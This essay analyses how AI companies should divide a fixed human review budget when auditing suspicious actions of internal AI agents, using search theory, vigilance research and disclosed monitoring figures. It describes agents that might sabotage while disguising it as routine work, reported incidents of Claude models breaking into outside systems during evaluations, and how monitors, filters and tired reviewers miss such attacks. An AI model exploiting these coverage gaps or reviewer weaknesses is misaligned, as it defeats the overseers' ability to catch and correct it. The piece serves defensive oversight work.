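# How to spend a fixed audit budget when human reviewers miss attacks: many short reviews, fewer long ones, or several reviewers per action

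## The audit budget, and what changes when reviewers can miss an attack

Companies that build advanced AI systems also use them internally. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own by running commands and editing files, write code, manage computing jobs and help train later models. An agent with this much access could do deliberate harm and make it look like ordinary work. Some companies therefore run a monitor, an automated system (usually another AI model) that reads the agents' actions and gives each one a suspicion score. People then check some of the suspicious actions. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study from the AI governance institute GovAI, describes this arrangement at Anthropic and OpenAI. The monitoring is "offline" because people review actions after the agents have carried them out, so catching a harmful action can expose the agent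 and limit the damage but can't stop the action itself. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), OpenAI's monitor reads each session after it ends and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers.

The monitors produce far more suspicious cases than people can read. Anthropic reported in its February 2026 risk report that its monitor produced about 10,000 positives a week. Other models filter and summarise these, and a researcher reads the summaries plus about 20 full transcripts. By August, about 50 cases a week went to manual review, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reader's blog post about a later report. Hospitals ran into the same problem earlier. Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, studied Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff open electronic patient records about 1.8 million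 times on a workday. Those accesses set off more than 30,000 alerts, far more than the privacy officials can investigate.

An organisation with a fixed number of reviewer-hours can spend them on short reviews of many actions (breadth), long reviews of a few (depth), or several reviewers for the same action (redundancy). *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), a paper on audit design, treats a cap on the number of audits separately from a price for each further audit. An organisation that pays per audit can buy another whenever it looks worthwhile, but under a fixed budget, every extra minute spent on one action leaves less time for the others.

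### The terms

A flagged action is one whose suspicion score makes it a candidate for human review, and the flagged actions form a queue. An audit is a human review of one flagged action to decide whether it is an attack. An attack is a deliberately harmful action that its author wants to go unnoticed. Coverage is the probability that a given action is audited. Recall is the probability that an audit of an attack identifies it. A false alarm is a harmless action that a reviewer judges to be an attack.

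| | Nobody audits it | Reviewer clears it | Reviewer judges it an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Missed through lack of coverage | Missed through lack of recall | Caught |
| Harmless action | Passes | Passes, at the cost of reviewer time | False alarm |

The audit threshold is the suspicion score above which people audit an action. Under a fixed budget, a lower threshold sends reviewers more actions and leaves them less time for each, so the choice of threshold also affects recall.

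The two kinds of missed attack look the same from outside because no one raises an alarm in either case, but they call for different remedies. There is some evidence that both occur in practice. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a language model as an auditor on 81 unsafe and 68 safe runs by AI agents, so its results are not direct evidence about human reviewers. When the auditor examined every action, it identified 81.5% of the unsafe runs and missed nearly a fifth. When a gate chose which actions to audit, it identified 72.8% with about 71% fewer audit calls.

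Ten unsafe runs were found only by the full audit. In five of them, the gate failed because the records gave the number of the button an agent had clicked but not its label, so the gate had no basis for assessing the click. In the other five, the auditor had reviewed the relevant actions but judged them too leniently or returned too few suspicious verdicts to classify the run as unsafe. More audits would have helped with the gate's failures, but much less with actions the auditor had already seen and let through.

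### The detection identity

For an attack to come to light, the monitor has to flag it, somebody has to audit it, and the reviewer has to recognise it. The probabilities multiply:

chance of catching an attack = chance that the monitor flags it × coverage × recall

Coverage times recall gives the detection probability, which is the chance that reviewers catch an attack once the monitor has flagged it. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of attacks, people audit half of the flagged attacks, and reviewers recognise 60% of the attacks they audit. The overall chance of catching an attack is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 27%. Leaving out recall would give 45%.

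The identity always holds, provided each factor is measured on the attacks that got through the step before. Coverage must therefore be the share of attacks in the queue that people audit. If they audit the highest-scoring quarter of the queue, that share may well be more than a quarter. Recall must be measured on the attacks that reach a reviewer, because a test with crude, obvious attacks would overstate it.

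Because the factors are multiplied, one small factor also limits the product. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company's monitors read 0.2% of one broad category of internal traffic. According to the post, all the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating happened in that category. A single exchange there has at most a 0.2% chance of being flagged, however good the reviewers are, though an attack that takes many exchanges has more chances to be flagged.

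Published figures for these factors in real systems are scarcer for the stages closer to the human reviewer. Anthropic reported in February that its monitor flagged 91% of 187 synthetic trajectories (invented records of an agent at work) containing subtle attacks. That figure excludes the filter after the monitor, which discards 95% of the flags. In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic described a small test of this filter. Staff mixed five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day of traffic, and four made it through. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%, so it is a very rough estimate. In live use, the monitor flagged two incidents in which a model had mass-deleted computing jobs by mistake, but the filter never passed them on to a person.

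The last factor has no figure. In the April update, the company admitted that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned behaviour, and that they might miss subtle cases. GovAI asks companies to publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review and, separately, the share of those that reviewers then escalate, which is the reviewers' recall. GovAI is also unimpressed by OpenAI's report that its monitor flags everything employees have flagged independently. That result shows little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

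### What follows from assuming that reviewers never miss

Much of the formal work on auditing sets recall to 1, meaning that reviewers catch every error they audit. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption explicitly. In its model, an AI system proposes a stream of decisions, each with a confidence score. An expert audits every decision that scores below a threshold and occasionally spot-checks others at random. The threshold moves as the audits find errors, and the paper proves that the share of errors nobody audits settles close to a target α. The expert is assumed to correct every error they audit, so an error survives only if nobody audits it.

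This is a sensible assumption for some of their applications, such as labelling data, where the expert's answer more or less defines the right one. It is a poor one for attacks that their author designed to look innocent. Put recall r back in, and suppose that misses are equally likely at every confidence level. The share of errors that survive is then α + (1 − α)(1 − r): those nobody audited, plus those a reviewer saw and cleared. With a target of 10% and a recall of 0.6, 46% of the errors survive. The procedure would give no warning of this either, because the threshold responds only to errors that the auditor reports. (Separately, the authors caution that their guarantee may be weak when errors are rare, and attacks presumably are.)

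Yan and colleagues make the same assumption, but less explicitly. To get the probability of detecting a violation, their model multiplies the chance that the violation triggers each type of alert by the expected share of those alerts that officials audit, then adds the results. It includes no factor for the chance that an audit misses the violation. Each type of alert also has a fixed audit cost, so officials can choose which alerts to audit but not how thoroughly to audit them.

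In models like these, the assumptions alone make breadth the best choice. If the shortest possible audit finds every attack, a longer audit or a second reviewer finds nothing more, so all the hours should go to covering more actions.

When reviewers can miss attacks, the best way to spend the budget depends on how recall responds to effort, which is harder to measure than average recall. Longer reviews are worthwhile only if recall rises with time. If reviewers recognised 60% of attacks however long they looked, extra minutes would be wasted despite the imperfect recall, and every plan with one reviewer per action would miss the same 40% of the attacks it reviewed. A second reviewer helps only by catching some of the attacks the first one missed.

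### What a clean audit proves

Imperfect recall also changes what people can conclude when a reviewer finds nothing. Take an action that has probability p of being an attack before the audit, and a reviewer with recall r who never raises a false alarm. The reviewer clears the action in two situations: it is an attack and the reviewer misses it, with probability p(1 − r), or it is harmless, with probability 1 − p. The total is 1 − pr. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that a cleared action is an attack is

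p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

With p = 10% and r = 0.5, this comes to 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, so a clean audit by such a reviewer roughly halves the probability of an attack. At a recall of 0.9 the probability falls to 1.1%, and at 0.2 it falls only to 8.2%. False alarms change the result only a little. If the reviewer also objected to one harmless action in ten, the 5.3% would become 5.8%.

A clean audit multiplies the odds that an action is an attack by 1 − r, where r is the reviewer's recall. If an action has a 10% chance of being an attack, its odds are 1 to 9, and a clean audit with a recall of 0.5 lowers them to 1 to 18. Only a recall of 1 would lower them to zero, but people tend to treat any cleared action as if it were certainly safe.

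The formula is standard in search theory, the branch of operations research that deals with finding lost objects. When the US Navy looked for the submarine *Scorpion* in 1968, the searchers divided the seabed into squares. They estimated the probability that each square held the wreck, and the probability that a search of that square would find it if it was there. When they searched a square without success, they lowered its probability, but not to zero, and raised the probabilities of the other squares. Similarly, in an audit queue known to contain exactly one attack, each clean audit makes the other actions a little more suspect.

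The same calculation works for a whole week of audits if recall is replaced by the overall chance of catching an attack. If there is a 10% chance that an attack happened during the week, and the system catches 27% of attacks, a week without a catch lowers that 10% to 7.5%. Anthropic wrote in February that neither its monitors nor its employees had found any action in real use that would contribute significantly to its main sabotage scenarios. It is hard to say how reassuring this is without a figure for how often the human reviewers catch attacks.

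In the summer of 2026, an audit by Anthropic turned out to have missed an incident. The company had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and had reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In August a fourth turned up. The failure was one of coverage, because the scan had left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

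Finding all four again is some evidence of good recall, but four is a small number. Anthropic's newer set of monitors, when run on the incidents, would also have missed the one that worried the company most, because the model's reasoning led them to wrongly treat the environment as a simulation.

### A running example

An invented case lets us compare breadth, depth and redundancy on equal terms. A monitor has flagged 400 actions, and exactly one of them is an attack. The reviewers have 2,400 minutes in total, which is one person's 40-hour week.

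Recall is assumed to rise with the length of the audit as r(t) = 1 − exp(−t/12), with t in minutes. This curve means that a reviewer who has not yet noticed the attack has the same small chance of noticing it in each minute. Recall is 63% after 12 minutes, and another 12 minutes catch 63% of the attacks still missed, so the early minutes are the most productive. Nobody has measured this curve. It leaves out the time a reviewer needs to understand the context before noticing anything, and the attacks a reviewer wouldn't recognise in any amount of time.

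The monitor's scores help locate the attack. The attack is among the 100 highest-scoring actions with probability 0.6 and among the top 200 with probability 0.8. If the scores were worthless, these probabilities would be 0.25 and 0.5. So each action in the top 100 has a 0.6% chance of being the attack, each in the next 100 has a 0.2% chance, and each in the bottom half has a 0.1% chance.

| Plan | Actions audited | Reviewers per action | Minutes per reviewer | Total minutes | Coverage of the attack |
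|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | All 400 | 1 | 6 | 2,400 | 1.0 |
| Depth | Top 100 | 1 | 24 | 2,400 | 0.6 |
| Redundancy | Top 200 | 2 | 6 | 2,400 | 0.8 |

This example assigns no penalty to false alarms, which makes all three plans look better than they are, especially breadth. A reviewer who wrongly objected to 5% of the 399 harmless actions in the queue would trigger about 20 needless investigations a week.

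If recall were 1, breadth would catch the attack every time, redundancy 80% of the time and depth 60%, as the last column shows. Under the recall curve, reviewers can miss an attack, so each figure must be multiplied by the chance that they recognise the attack when they see it. That chance is lowest for breadth, even though breadth has the best coverage.

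## How often human reviewers miss attacks, and how workload changes it

Some evidence about how often reviewers miss attacks comes from a related task, in which people approve or reject an AI agent's commands while it works.

### People who approve agents' commands

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks users for permission before it runs many commands. In August 2026, the company instead made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a classifier blocks risky actions and lets the rest through. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), includes an experiment on how well people handle the permission prompts.

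The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate for such testers is probably between about 12% and 16%. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including nearly all of those that people caught.

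Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so these figures compare different testers rather than track one person getting tired. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to swap in the dangerous command, or say how many testers reached 50 prompts. If testers who approve without reading also get through more prompts, they would make up more of the later group, which would account for some of the decline. The decline is steep enough that fatigue or habit probably explains much of it, but the experiment can't show how much.

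The company was also justifying a product change, and a lower figure for human reviewers made the new default look better. That is a reason to be cautious about details such as the choice of commands, which the announcement doesn't list.

For an audit budget, the bigger problem is that approving prompts is a different job from auditing. A developer who gets a prompt wants to finish a task, and nearly all the earlier prompts were harmless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts also show the command but not its effect on the user's files, which makes an informed decision hard even for someone who reads them. An auditor's whole job is to look for attacks. Auditors can also read what the agent did before and after the action, and a monitor has already marked it as suspicious. These differences should make their recall higher than 13.6%. But the commands in the experiment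 were clearly dangerous, while attackers try to make theirs look innocent, so recall in an audit could also be lower.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. People also reject plans that are merely clumsy, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch attacks. Still, the difference suggests that reviewers' attention depends on how often they have to review something and on what they get to see.

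*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models human reviewers as having limited attention. Every action that an automated guard escalates to a reviewer uses up some of that attention, even if the action is harmless. A guard that escalates 500 actions a day may therefore be less safe than one that escalates five, because the reviewer has stopped reading by the time the dangerous action arrives. The results come from modelling rather than observing reviewers, so they show how fatigue would affect a review policy but not how quickly people tire.

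### A game in which threats were common

Reviewers did much better in a browser game than in Anthropic's experiment. Players of the game approve or deny an AI agent's commands against the clock. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* is the game developer's analysis of over 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. The average player missed about a third of the threats.

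The miss rate varied a lot with the kind of threat, even though the pool of players and the time pressure were the same. Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, 23.8% of those that made lasting changes to the system, 33.4% of those that sent data out or ran untrusted code, and 35.0% of those that reached beyond the agent's task.

Players also raised many false alarms. They blocked one harmless command 59% of the time, and two others 45% and 43% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. A reviewer who blocks every command has perfect recall, so recall means little without the false alarm rate.

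In some respects, the game probably understates how often reviewers miss attacks. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players were warned to expect them. A play lasted only about ten decisions on average, which is unlikely to tire anyone. Misses rose towards the end of a play, but the developer notes that this may be due to the stress of the clock running out. The time limit, however, probably made players do worse than they would have at their own pace.

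Players caught roughly 66% of threats and Anthropic's testers caught 14%. The people, the commands and the instructions all differed, so the whole gap shouldn't be attributed to one cause. One difference that researchers have long studied is how often threats appear. About a third of what the players saw was a threat, whereas the testers saw one threat in a whole session.

### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in images made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also answered "no tool" much faster when tools were rare.

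Professionals show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones to the ordinary work of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread these cases over nine months, so cancer prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12% of the cancers.

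The radiologists missed fifteen cancers in ordinary work. In the later session, all six readers found seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the signs were visible. The main weakness of the design is that the two conditions differed in more than prevalence, since one was real clinical work and the other was obviously a test. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher with real patients, which would have narrowed the gap.

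Prevalence in these experiments never fell below about 1%, and attacks on an AI company may be far rarer than that. Mitroff and Biggs studied much lower rates in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, using data from a game about finding illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Regularly finding other illegal items did not keep players alert to the rarest ones. An auditor who often catches agents making careless mistakes could also be poor at spotting deliberate sabotage.

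There is strong evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that low prevalence did not reliably change how well people told targets from other items, but greatly increased how much evidence they demanded before reporting a target. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy.

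When targets are rare, people mostly become more reluctant to raise the alarm. Reviewers on a fixed budget could therefore catch a larger share of attacks by objecting more readily, without spending more time on each action. They would also raise more false alarms, which somebody has to investigate.

There are two reasons to expect rarity to have a smaller effect in audits than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found signs that small studies with dramatic results were more likely to be published. They also found a larger effect in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right, which auditors of AI agents seldom do. In some experiments without such feedback, rarity had the opposite effect, and people sorting ambiguous items counted more of them as members of the rare category. Judging whether an agent's odd behaviour amounts to an attack may be closer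 to that task than to spotting a tool in a picture. No published study appears to have tested which way rarity shifts the judgments of auditors of AI agents.

Researchers have tried many ways to stop people from missing more targets when targets are rare, with little success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several remedies that Wolfe's group tested, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that helped was short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also produced more false alarms. Elsewhere, researchers used eye trackers to show people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, but this did not reduce the effect.

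In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered known targets through a search task instead of presenting them in bursts. Their 102 students looked for a T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary trials contained a T. Adding 50 planted Ts to a block of 250 ordinary trials made the students better at finding the other Ts, without a noticeable rise in false alarms. In a second experiment, people looked for two different letters and improved mainly at finding the one the researchers had planted more often. Planted attacks might therefore make reviewers better at catching the kinds of attack the company has already thought of, but do little to help them catch other kinds.

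Planted targets also take up reviewing time. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared two ways of using the same effort on simulated screening tasks. In one, two people looked at every image. In the other, one person looked at each image and used the time saved to review planted targets, which raised the overall prevalence of targets to 44%. In the more realistic of their two experiments, people found more real targets when there were planted ones, but also raised more false alarms. Their ability to distinguish images with targets from those without was about the same under both arrangements.

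### One estimate from financial fraud

Like reviewers looking for attacks, and unlike radiologists, financial auditors face people who actively hide what they have done. But nobody can count the frauds that stay hidden. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, got around this by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and short sellers examined those clients with unusual suspicion.

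Suppose that before the scandal, the share of companies committing fraud was the same among Andersen's clients as elsewhere, and call it F. In ordinary companies, a fraction d of the frauds comes to light, so the observed rate is F × d. Among Andersen's former clients, heavy scrutiny exposes a higher fraction s, so the observed rate is F × s. Dividing the first rate by the second cancels F and leaves d/s. Since s can't be more than 1, d/s is at least as large as d, so it gives an upper bound on the share of frauds detected in normal times.

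Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is that 33% of frauds come to light, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. The true share may be lower. The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, which the authors support with earlier research on the quality of Andersen's audits. The data also cover alleged fraud, because most of these cases end in settlements.

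The one-in-three figure is closer to the detection identity's overall chance of catching an attack. It isn't an individual auditor's recall, because it includes frauds that nobody looked into as well as frauds that an auditor looked at and passed, and because journalists, regulators and others made some of the catches. Still, it suggests that a well-funded profession with legal powers can miss most of what it exists to find.

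### Measuring recall with planted attacks

An organisation can measure its own reviewers by planting attacks and counting how many they catch. Airports in many countries routinely do this with X-ray machines that add an image of a gun or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag. Screeners who miss too many of these images in a month have to retrain. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use their method in the same way. None of their radiologists reported recognising that a case was planted during ordinary work, and the system disclosed this only when someone tried to enter a final abnormal report.

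A useful estimate of recall, the share of attacks that reviewers recognise, takes many tests. If reviewers recognise 30 of 50 planted attacks, the estimated recall is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 46% to 72%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. Adding one planted attack a week to those 50 would take nearly a year to produce 50 tests, and by then both the agents and the reviewers' tools would have changed. Adding ten a week would take five weeks, but one case in six would then be an attack, and the low-prevalence research suggests that reviewers would be unusually good at finding them.

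Planted tests tend to overstate recall because they make attacks more common and reviewers more alert. Staff can also plant only the attacks they can imagine, and an artificial transcript may contain small oddities that give it away. Tests can instead understate recall if staff make them harder to catch than real attacks. Tests should enter ahead of the monitor and the filters, so that reviewers see only the attacks that get through those stages.

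### Measuring recall from the overlap of two reviewers

Another method, capture-recapture, needs no planted attacks. Ecologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many turn up in a second catch. If most of the second catch is marked, the first catch must have covered most of the population. The same method works for two reviewers who separately audit the same actions.

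Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 attacks, the second finds 10, and six attacks appear on both lists.

| | Second reviewer finds it | Second reviewer misses it |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer finds it | 6 | 6 |
| First reviewer misses it | 4 | Unknown |

The first reviewer found six of the second reviewer's 10 attacks, which suggests a recall of 60%. If 12 attacks are 60% of the total, there were 20. The two reviewers found 16 different attacks between them, so about four escaped both. The general formula is

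estimated total = (first reviewer's finds × second reviewer's finds) / finds in common

For small numbers, statisticians prefer a slightly adjusted version called Chapman's formula, which gives 19.4 instead of 20 with these figures. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses Chapman's formula to estimate how many infections go unreported.

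The method assumes that the two reviewers' chances of catching an attack are independent. In practice, some attacks are harder than others for every reviewer to spot. Suppose there were 30 attacks, 10 of which neither reviewer could recognise. The counts in the table and the estimate of 20 would be the same, but the first reviewer's true recall would be 12 out of 30, or 40%. The estimate leaves out attacks that no reviewer can recognise, and those may be the most dangerous ones.

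The estimate can also come out too high. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* compared lists of breast cancer patients from three sources. Two of the lists shared fewer patients than chance would predict, so those two alone gave an estimate of 958 cases. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to about 803. False alarms can also inflate the estimate, because two reviewers who flag different harmless actions will have long lists with little in common.

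The method needs attacks to count, and if neither reviewer finds any, the formula divides zero by zero. Even in software inspection, where defects are plentiful, *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates. An AI company could apply the method to more common problems, such as agents exceeding their permissions by mistake, but this would measure its reviewers' recall for mistakes rather than for attacks. Planted attacks seem better for deliberate sabotage, and the overlap between reviewers' findings can help check how much the reviewers differ.

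### What AI companies disclose

Neither method has produced a public miss rate for the people who review internal AI agents. GovAI concluded in 2026 that outsiders can't tell how effective offline monitoring is overall from what Anthropic and OpenAI publish, and it knew of no other company that had published anything on the subject. It asks companies to report the results of tests with synthetic attacks, how much of their agents' output they monitor in each type of deployment, and how long it takes to detect an attack. It also asks that the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, since the test results mean little otherwise.

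An outside evaluator with access to a company's systems could check some of this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators examine which flags reach a person, how past flags were handled, and whether reviewers acted soon enough to prevent harm. This would be expensive. When the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research examined how OpenAI's agents had behaved in one security incident, they spent six days on site instead of the planned two, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000. The findings may also become outdated quickly, because companies keep changing how they monitor their agents.

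### Why one recall curve is not enough

Recall varies with the kind of attack, with how rare attacks are, and probably with how many decisions the reviewer has already made. The choice of audit plan affects at least the last two. In the running example, breadth and redundancy both require 400 six-minute audits a week, or 80 a day, while depth requires 100, or 20 a day. If reviewers tire with the number of decisions they make rather than the hours they work, depth has an advantage that the example's recall curve leaves out. All three plans take 40 hours, so depth has no such advantage if only hours matter. Anthropic's experiment can't distinguish between the two effects.

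The plans also differ in how often reviewers encounter attacks. Attacks make up 0.25% of the reviewed actions under breadth, and an expected 0.4% under redundancy and 0.6% under depth, because those two plans concentrate on actions with higher scores. In the illegal-items game, recall rose from 27% to 92% as prevalence rose from 0.15% to 1%, a range that includes all three plans. Rarity may affect auditors less than it affected those players, but a company that measures recall under one plan can't assume it will be the same under another.

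## The case for short reviews of many actions

Even a brief audit has some chance of catching an attack that would otherwise certainly get through. If recall also rises fastest in the first minutes of an audit, keeping a reviewer on one action while equally suspicious ones go unread wastes time.

### Why splitting the time catches more

Let r(t) be a reviewer's recall after t minutes on an action. Suppose that r(0) = 0, since a reviewer who spends no time finds nothing, and that r is concave, meaning that each minute adds less than the one before. Suppose also that the reviewer has T minutes to spend on two actions, each with probability p of being an attack. Spending all T minutes on one action catches an attack with probability p × r(T).

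Now move s of those minutes to the other action. On a concave curve that starts at zero, a fraction of the time yields more than that fraction of the recall:

r(s) > (s/T) × r(T) and r(T − s) > ((T − s)/T) × r(T)

The two fractions add up to 1, so r(s) + r(T − s) is greater than r(T), and splitting the time catches more attacks. The same reasoning applies to any number of equally suspicious actions. If one has more time than another, evening out their times catches more, so the best plan gives each action the same number of minutes.

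The gain can be large. On the running example's curve, r(t) = 1 − exp(−t/12), a 24-minute audit of one action has a recall of 86%. Four six-minute audits of different actions take the same total time and have a recall of only 39% each, but together they are 1.8 times as likely to catch an attack because they cover four times as many actions.

### Dividing the time when some actions are more suspicious

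In a real queue, some actions deserve more time than others. Search theory, which grew out of the US Navy's hunt for submarines in the Second World War, offers a way to divide that time. Koopman's *The Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1953) showed mathematically how to divide limited effort between two related tasks. De Guenin's *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1961) extended the theory beyond the exponential curve used in the running example. The US Coast Guard's rescue-planning software still relies on search theory.

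For audits, the problem is to choose the minutes t₁, t₂ and so on that maximise

p₁ × r(t₁) + p₂ × r(t₂) + …

without exceeding the budget. One more minute on action i raises the total by about pᵢ × r′(tᵢ), where r′ is the slope of the recall curve. Hong (2023), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, describes this quantity as a "rate of return". If two audited actions have different rates, moving a minute from the lower to the higher catches more. So in the best plan, all audited actions have the same rate of return when their audits end. An action gets no time at all if even its first minute would return less than that.

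For the exponential curve, solving for the minutes gives

tᵢ = 12 × ln(pᵢ / m)

for every action with pᵢ above m, and zero for the rest. The budget determines m, and a larger budget means a lower m. The constant also has a concrete meaning. After tᵢ minutes, the chance that action i is the attack and the reviewer has missed it is pᵢ × exp(−tᵢ/12). The rule keeps reviewers on each action until this chance has fallen to m, and skips actions that start below it.

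In the running example, 2,400 minutes bring m down to about 0.13%.

| Group | Chance that each action is the attack | Minutes each | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 0.6% | 18.6 | 79% |
| Next 100 | 0.2% | 5.4 | 36% |
| Bottom 200 | 0.1% | 0 | 0% |

This plan catches the attack 54.5% of the time. The simplest breadth plan, which spends six minutes on each of the 400 actions, does badly when the monitor's scores are informative, catching the attack only 39.3% of the time. The depth plan, which spends 24 minutes on each of the top 100, catches it 51.9% of the time. That is slightly below 54.5% because the 24th minute on a top action adds less than the first minute on any action outside the top 100, even one in the bottom half of the queue.

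When the top two groups both get some time, an action in the first gets 13.2 minutes more than one in the second, whatever the budget, because it is three times as suspicious and 12 × ln 3 is 13.2. If the budget is less than about 22 hours a week, all the time should go to the top 100 actions. The bottom half should get some only when the budget passes about 50 hours. A team with more reviewers should therefore audit more actions as well as spend longer on each.

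Reviewers could come very close to this plan using only short reviews. *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game* (Bui, Lidbetter and Lin, 2023) describes David Blackwell's rule that a searcher should always look next in the place with the highest chance of success per minute. That is the probability that the target is there, times the probability that one look would find it if it is, divided by the length of the look. Each failed look lowers the figure for that place. If each look is a six-minute review, the budget allows 400 of them. Reviewers following the rule would go through the top 100 actions three times and then the next 100 once, which also catches 54.5%. But this assumes that a reviewer can return to an action and carry on without rereading.

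### What happens when the monitor's scores are poor

If the scores are uninformative, each of the 400 actions has the same 0.25% chance of being the attack, and it is best to split the audit budget equally among them. Hong (2026) proves this in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* for any concave detection curve that meets the usual smoothness conditions, provided the curve is the same for every action. Short reviews of many actions still catch 39.3% of attacks in this case, while the rate for long reviews of fewer actions falls to 21.6%.

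Auditing every action equally catches 39.3% of attacks, wherever they are in the queue. The plan in the table catches 79% of attacks in the top 100 and none in the bottom half, so its overall result depends on whether the monitor ranks attacks as well as the company believes. Hong gives examples in which the plan that is best by the searcher's own estimates does worse than another, because the target is somewhere the searcher thought unlikely. If the monitor's scores turned out to be worthless, the plan in the table would catch only 28.8% of attacks, fewer than equal audits would.

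The scores don't have to be very good, though. The plan in the table would still do as well as equal audits if the attack had a 39% chance of being in the top 100, instead of the assumed 60%, and a 23% chance of being in the next 100. If a company can't show that its monitor does at least this well on realistic attacks, it has a good reason to spread its audits more evenly.

### Whether a short review finds anything

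The proof fails if reviewers find little in the first minutes of an audit. A reviewer may need several minutes just to work out what the agent was doing, in which case six-minute audits could be nearly useless however many actions they cover.

Airport screening offers some support for a curve that rises steeply at first. In *Two-component model of security inspection*, Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger analysed how 416 screeners judged 40 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a bomb. For each screener, they fitted a curve in which the chance of having found the bomb rises with search time and levels off roughly exponentially. The curve explained about 80% of the variation on average. However, the screeners decided when to answer, so the data don't directly show how often they would have found the bomb if somebody had cut the search short.

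The curve levels off, but this need not change the best division of minutes. If reviewers could never recognise more than 70% of attacks, and this ceiling were the same for every action, every plan's result would shrink by the same proportion. The curve's other component, a stretch of time in which the screener isn't searching, is a bigger problem for many short reviews, because a reviewer loses some similar time in every audit.

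Radiologists can recognise abnormal mammograms more often than chance after an even shorter look. *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) examined how 23 radiologists judge mammograms after a momentary glimpse. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, experts with unlimited time did not do dramatically better than experts with half a second. Untrained people did no better than chance in either condition.

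Unlike an image, a record of an agent's commands doesn't show the reviewer everything at once. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine even though the script can contain any code. Supporters of short reviews can reply that the company should prepare the material first, by opening the script and listing which files the agent changed. That seems right, but nobody appears to have measured how much this preparation would raise recall in a six-minute audit.

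Training may also help. In the airport study, 82 of the screeners had completed an average of 88 sessions on a computer program that teaches people to recognise threats. They were much better than the other screeners at telling bags with bombs from harmless ones, and took an average of 5.7 seconds to find a bomb, compared with 9.1 for the others. Ghylin and colleagues compared existing groups, so something other than training could explain some of the difference, but its size suggests that practice makes the early part of the curve steeper.

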